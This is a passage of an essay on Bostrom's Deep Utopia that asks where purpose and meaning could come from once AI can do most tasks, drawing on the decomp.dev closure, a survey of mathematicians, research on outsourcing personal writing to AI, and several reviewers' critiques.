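Hobbyists who decompiled old video games, recreating the source code from the finished program, had a different experience. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that a game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev hosted their tools and showed how much of each game they had finished. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, had designed the site to turn the work into a game, with a completion percentage that rose by fractions of a percent.

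Encounter closed the site in October 2026, saying AI had broken the community side of decompilation. People with AI subscriptions were taking volunteers' code, finishing it with AI and contributing little or nothing back. Encounter called the result "a hollow numbers game" and could no longer track which projects humans were leading.

Decompilation was hard because nobody knew an easier way, not because the volunteers had chosen to make it hard. When an easier way appeared, they had no agreed rule against it and no reliable way to enforce one. Outsiders could also reach their shared goal first. A stranger with an AI agent could finish a volunteer's project, whereas a stranger with a chess program can't finish two other people's game. The closure doesn't show that working by hand has lost its appeal, and anyone can still do it in private. Many of the hobbyists also wanted the code itself,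 to preserve a game, modify it or run it on a new machine. For them AI was partly good news, and Encounter agreed that it could speed up the work considerably with human guidance and review.

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports survey answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to do so over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the same survey that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated, while 55% disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, and its organisers call it an informal temperature check. Almost everyone replied before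 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may have changed since.

The written answers are more relevant to whether limits hold. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with those who did. If the field agreed on norms, this person would follow them strictly and might use AI even less than the norms allowed. Another refused to use it, in order to learn to solve problems, and saw students who used it publish more. A third used it for technical lemmas more often than they would have liked. These people had set themselves the kind of limit that Bostrom describes, or wanted to, but keeping it put them at a competitive disadvantage.

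Most of that discouragement comes from the job market. Romero reports that 76% of respondents expected AI to make tenure-track posts harder to get, but a solved world would have no such posts to compete for. The survey therefore can't show how many mathematicians would lose heart if their careers weren't at risk. One respondent spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, then saw AI immediately find a much shorter one, and now feels that coming up with technical proofs is meaningless. Another, however, thinks that quitting because AI is better makes no sense for anyone who believes mathematics is beautiful in itself.

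Brandenberger and colleagues tell a story that would be awkward for self-imposed limits even if no careers were at stake. The members of a research group had committed to solving an open problem in the traditional way, with little use of AI and none for ideas. They described their progress to a visiting student, who afterwards sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Everyone in the group had kept to the limit. They could still have looked for a proof of their own, as students do with textbook exercises, but because of one outsider they would no longer be solving an open problem.

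## A friend who wants you to do it yourself: purposes that come from other people

The accountant invented her goals for the coastal path, the golf course and Everest, so she can also drop them. Bostrom told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that some people will want purposes that are "realer or more natural", and he thinks other people can supply such purposes.

In Bostrom's example, person A cares about person B and wants B's preferences to be satisfied. B wants A to do a certain thing on her own. A has to do it herself, because nothing else would give B what he wants.

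Say A is the accountant, and B is an old friend who grew up by the sea and wants her to walk the whole coastal path. A machine could fly her to the end or walk the path for her, but he wants her to have walked it herself. Golf also gave her a goal that no machine could meet for her, but only because she had made doing it herself part of the goal. She can change that goal if she gets tired of golf, whereas the walk is something her friend wants. He will still want her to finish if she gets tired on the path, and Bostrom calls this a real purpose because only her friend can let her off.

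The example works only if she cares about her friend's preferences and not just his feelings. If she only wanted him to be happy, a machine could lift his mood while she stayed at home, or she could lie to him about the walk, but neither would give him what he wants. His wish also has to be big enough. If he wants her to pass the salt, she has a reason to act, but a purpose on Bostrom's definition takes sustained effort and draws on her abilities.

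### A purpose as a gift

Bostrom says that people could give a friend a purpose by adopting a new preference that the friend do something, or by setting themselves up to be happier if the friend does it. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review by Ginevra Davis, calls this the "gift of purpose". People already give small gifts of this kind, as when a father asks his four-year-old to stir the cake mix even though he could do it faster himself.

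It is hard to say whether a purpose like this is natural or artificial. If a natural purpose is one that a person did not make up herself, then the accountant's is natural even if her friend invented the wish for her benefit. But suppose she asked him to invent it, and invented one for him in return. Each would have a purpose the other had made up, but together they would only have done what a golfer does alone, which is to make up a goal in order to have one.

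It seems better to ask why the friend wants her to do it. Her purpose is natural if he would want her to walk the path even if she had plenty of other things to do, and artificial if he would lose interest once she found something else to do, even though he, rather than she, made it up.

Alexander finds the invented version "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, and alters their own brain if they can't stay sad otherwise. The friend makes a difference by climbing, because that ends the other person's misery. The person who makes the pledge agrees to it because giving somebody a purpose also makes a difference.

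This arrangement is worse than "gimmicky". The friend was fine before the pledge, so a successful climb only puts him back where he started, and a failed one leaves him miserable for nothing. The pledge creates a problem so that the climber can solve it, like a town lighting fires to keep its fire brigade busy. Bostrom's own version is kinder because the friend becomes happier if the climber succeeds, but the friend still has to turn down easier ways of becoming happy. Bostrom admits that the case of A and B is "a bit hokey", but says that subtler versions are quite common.

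Alexander suggests one himself, competing in something a community cares about, like the World Cup. Fans want their team to win whether or not the players need something to do, and they wouldn't be satisfied if a robot scored the goals. The accountant's golf would also gain a purpose from other people if she played for a club whose members cared about the result.

### Speeches, drawings and pilgrimages

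Greenberg offered Bostrom another example. Suppose a couple ask the accountant to speak at their wedding, and she gets an AI system to write the speech. Even if the speech is very good, they could be disappointed that she put no thought into it. They would have wanted her own words however busy she was, so nobody invented the purpose of writing it herself just to keep her occupied.

There is some evidence that people feel this way now. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants, who often thought worse of people for handing tasks to AI, especially personal tasks such as writing a love letter, an apology or wedding vows. According to the University of Kent's summary, participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier,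 even when the senders finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. They were much less critical of people who used AI to write code or plan a schedule. Senders seem to share the feeling. In five experiments that the researchers describe on PsyPost, people felt guiltier when they imagined using AI to write heartfelt messages to loved ones than when they imagined writing the messages themselves.

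It matters for Bostrom whether the couple want the accountant's effort itself or only the affection it reveals. Claessens and colleagues think that people value time and energy for their own sake, but also take a lack of effort as a sign that the sender cares less. If effort were only a sign, the accountant might have no purpose in writing the speech in a solved world, because a machine that could read her brain could show the couple exactly how fond of them she was. But probably few couples would accept the machine's report instead of the speech, which suggests that they want more than information.

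She could probably use AI without being caught. In research by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, described by the University of Michigan, people who didn't know how a message was written assumed a human had written it and thought well of the sender. But if the couple wanted her own words, they wouldn't be getting them, even if they never found out.

The same is true of things people make for each other. Cuthbertson mentions a handmade gift that expresses a particular feeling, and a child's drawing for her parents. A machine could copy the drawing exactly, and the parents would still want the one their daughter made. But a drawing takes only ten minutes to make, and people also need larger purposes in their lives.

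Bringing up the daughter is a bigger purpose. Bostrom told Bi that he saw value in continuing an existing relationship. That gives parents a good reason to carry on raising a child, but less reason to start with a newborn, who hardly has a bond with anyone yet. If a machine looked after her from the first day, her bond would be with the machine, and Bostrom's argument would count against handing her back to her parents. Parenthood also ends, or at least becomes less demanding. As Calum Chace explains in his review of the book, it would take up too little of a very long life to give the whole of that life a purpose.

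Traditions can last much longer. Bostrom points out that people would not be continuing a tradition if they built robots to perform its rituals. Alexander gives the examples of going to church at Easter and fasting on Yom Kippur, and suggests that an atheist might honour a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Because the grandmother is dead, she can't release them from that wish the way the friend could release the accountant from the coastal path.

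Levenstrong (2026), in *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter*, describes a tradition that has outlived its practical use. The Camino de Santiago is a thousand-year-old pilgrimage route to north-western Spain. Cars and trains made the walk unnecessary, and in 1985 fewer than a thousand people finished it. In 2025 several hundred thousand people walked it, and most flew to the start. Levenstrong argues that walking could become a real choice only once there was a faster way to travel. The revival shows that many people will take up a long walk that nobody needs them to do. It is weaker evidence that they feel the tradition calls on them, since some presumably come for the scenery or the exercise, and the tradition nearly died out before the revival.

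Alexander raises a further difficulty for religious traditions, which is that people might become intelligent enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none were, they would lose their reason to worship. If one were, they would know exactly what each act of worship achieved, and going to church might be no more meaningful than doing their taxes. He also asks how people could pray with no unmet needs, or atone when they could edit out their sinfulness. A family that cooks the same dish every New Year doesn't have this problem, because the custom doesn't depend on a belief that could turn out to be false.

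All of these purposes require people to keep wanting things from one another, and Bostrom isn't sure they will. He thinks AI companions might become better friends than most humans, in the same ways that some humans are better friends than others. Greenberg said it would matter a lot to him whether a companion was conscious. Bostrom replied that people who got used to AI companions might stop asking, and that some of the companions might be conscious anyway. He understands why people find this future repellent and isn't recommending it, but he wants to know whether the reaction is more than prejudice. If the couple had come to prefer their AI friends, they might never have asked the accountant to speak. Perhaps an AI friend could want her to do something herself, but if its makers had given it that wish to keep her busy, Alexander's objection would apply again.

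### Quiet values

Bostrom expects people in a solved world to discover many more reasons for doing things themselves. He compares these reasons to the stars, which are always there but are hidden by the sun during the day. Pain, injustice and the need to earn a living hide these reasons in the same way. If people dealt with these problems, they would begin to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors, or giving a beautiful shape to their lives and to the way they treat each other.

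Many of these values are broadly aesthetic, and the aesthetic significance of something often depends on who did it, why and how. The couple at the wedding already judge the speech this way. Bostrom suggests that lives might become more like works of art, and that people would often have to act for themselves to express what they wanted to.

He also thinks that people should give quiet values more weight once urgent needs are gone, as pupils widen in the dark. A sceptic could reply that people with little to do have always done this, often with silly results. Courtiers at Versailles fought over who could sit on a stool in front of the queen. They had become sensitive to very small things, and most of us think they had lost their sense of proportion.

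Bostrom therefore needs a way to tell a quiet value from a trivial one that bored people have inflated. One good sign of a quiet value would be that people already cared about it when doing so required great sacrifice. Poor families have often spent more than they could afford on a funeral, and soldiers have risked their lives to bring back their dead. Honouring the dead passes this test easily, though it also seems less quiet than Bostrom suggests, since people cared about it even when they had urgent needs. Giving one's life a beautiful shape is more doubtful, because fewer people have made sacrifices for it.

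### Does being wanted make a life meaningful?

The accountant could have friends who want a great deal from her and still wonder whether her life has a point. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, feeling that it does isn't enough. Chace calls the theory objectivist because it holds that people can't make their lives meaningful just by deciding they are. This matters in a plastic world, where anyone could otherwise settle the question by adjusting their own mind. Chace reports that Metz also looks for a life that improves overall as it goes on, with some originality and some help to others.

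Metz requires a meaningful life to actually produce value, and Hammerton explains that this requirement causes trouble in utopia. The wedding speech suggests that human effort could still meet it. The couple wanted the accountant's own words, so by writing them she produced something valuable that no machine could have produced for her. She can therefore meet the requirement, at least in a small way. The climber with the sad friend does worse, because she only removes a misery that he arranged for her to remove.

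Bostrom replied that people could still love and appreciate the good, and that utopia would give them better opportunities to do so than the present world. But two people might care equally about sick children, where one founds a hospital and the other lives in a world where no child is ever sick, and is deeply glad of it. The founder does better by Metz's requirement. Anyone who thinks meaning comes from making a difference will agree, since being glad doesn't make a difference. Bostrom's reply is therefore unlikely to change their mind.

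Bostrom develops the reply into his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace attributes the idea to Metz and explains that an encompassing purpose takes up much of a person's time and energy, and that a transcendental one reaches beyond their mundane life. Hammerton credits the theory to Bostrom and says it combines familiar elements in a somewhat original way.

The theory is demanding, even though it doesn't require people to produce anything good. To make a life meaningful, a purpose must fill much of that life and also reach beyond it. Golf can absorb a fanatic's whole life but hardly reaches beyond it, while the wedding speech is for other people but takes only a week. A religious tradition could meet both conditions, and perhaps so could a lifelong devotion to other people. Most of the smaller purposes that friends provide would keep the accountant busy and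 make her feel wanted, but they wouldn't make her life meaningful in Bostrom's sense unless they added up to something larger.

Hammerton's complaint about weighing pleasure against meaning matters in practice. Suppose the accountant could exchange her present life for one with a hundred times the pleasure and a tenth of the meaning. Bostrom gives her no way to tell whether she should accept. Anyone deciding whether to aim for utopia would face much the same choice.

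Hammerton would have liked Bostrom to defend the theory against its rivals, but he grants that Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which life in utopia could be highly meaningful. That finding is useful, but Bostrom developed the theory while asking how such lives could have meaning, so it is unsurprising that they can count as meaningful under it. Someone who already accepts Metz's theory still needs a reason to switch to Bostrom's.

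Hammerton allows that Bostrom may not have meant to go deeply into the theory of value. Bostrom does seem wary of giving a general answer. In a line that Chace quotes, he writes that asking someone the meaning of life "is like asking their recommendation for shoe size". If he is right, no single answer will fit everyone. But an answer can still be wrong for a particular person, so the accountant would need a way to find out which one fits her.

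### Could people do without a purpose?

Peter McCluskey, reviewing *Deep Utopia* on his blog in 2024, suspects that people may not need purpose as much as Bostrom assumes. Bostrom briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and McCluskey can't see why this is treated as a minor detail, since it seems to him a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. McCluskey expects that his own feelings about purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. He thinks Bostrom is too concerned with satisfying the values of the culture now debating AI, and he regards those values mostly as adaptations to recent conditions.

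This is a serious point, because deep redundancy would be much less of a problem if people gave up their attachment to purpose. But doing that usually takes a lot of work. A Zen monk may learn not to strive for results by sitting for hours a day under a strict routine. If the accountant could have his detachment installed overnight, she would miss the routine, which may itself be part of the benefit. As for present culture, the people who have to decide what future to aim for can only use the values they have, but they could take McCluskey's advice by leaving their descendants room to decide differently.

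David Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is more optimistic still. He asks what people would find meaningful if superintelligent AI brought about a eucatastrophe, a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He doubts that much meaning would disappear, and thinks the world might become far more meaningful. In his view, meaning exists only in the present, and people who look for it in the future overlook what is in front of them. He thinks that if AI left them with nothing to hope for, they would lose only an ineffective way of avoiding the present.

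Chapman also thinks that work is meaningful only for a minority. Many others enjoy their colleagues' company but not the tasks, and he suggests that they could have that company without the tedium in a greatly improved version of village life. He says that meanings fade all the time and that new ones always replace them. That may be true of a culture, but Scripter's argument about lost jobs still applies to individuals, who may not find a replacement.

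On Chapman's view, the accountant finds meaning in walking the coastal path, so reaching the end doesn't need to matter. This view fits a walk better than village life. Villagers used to depend on one another at harvest, in childbirth and when a roof caught fire, and much of their time together came from that. If they no longer needed one another's help, they would have to gather for another reason, most likely because their neighbours wanted them there. This is Bostrom's case of A and B, extended to a whole village.

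Davis objects in Arena Magazine that nobody much like the accountant would live in such a world. She argues that any humans who lived to see it would change, and would want to. She expects most inhabitants of a plastic utopia to be "post-evolutionary life forms" and minds without biological bodies, and wonders what world Bostrom is really writing about. Bostrom concedes much of this. He told Greenberg that we presumably shouldn't insist on humans in exactly their current form doing "the same old human things" for millions of years, and that living well in a solved world might mean giving up some of our values.

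Davis's objection is especially a problem for purposes that come from other people. The accountant can keep playing golf however strange her neighbours become, but her friend's wish gives her a purpose only while he still has it. If he expanded his mind a thousandfold, he might stop caring whether she walked the coastal path. He might also keep caring, just as parents who can draw far better than their four-year-old still want her drawing because they love her. The accountant's purpose could survive a similar gap if her friend stayed that attached to her.
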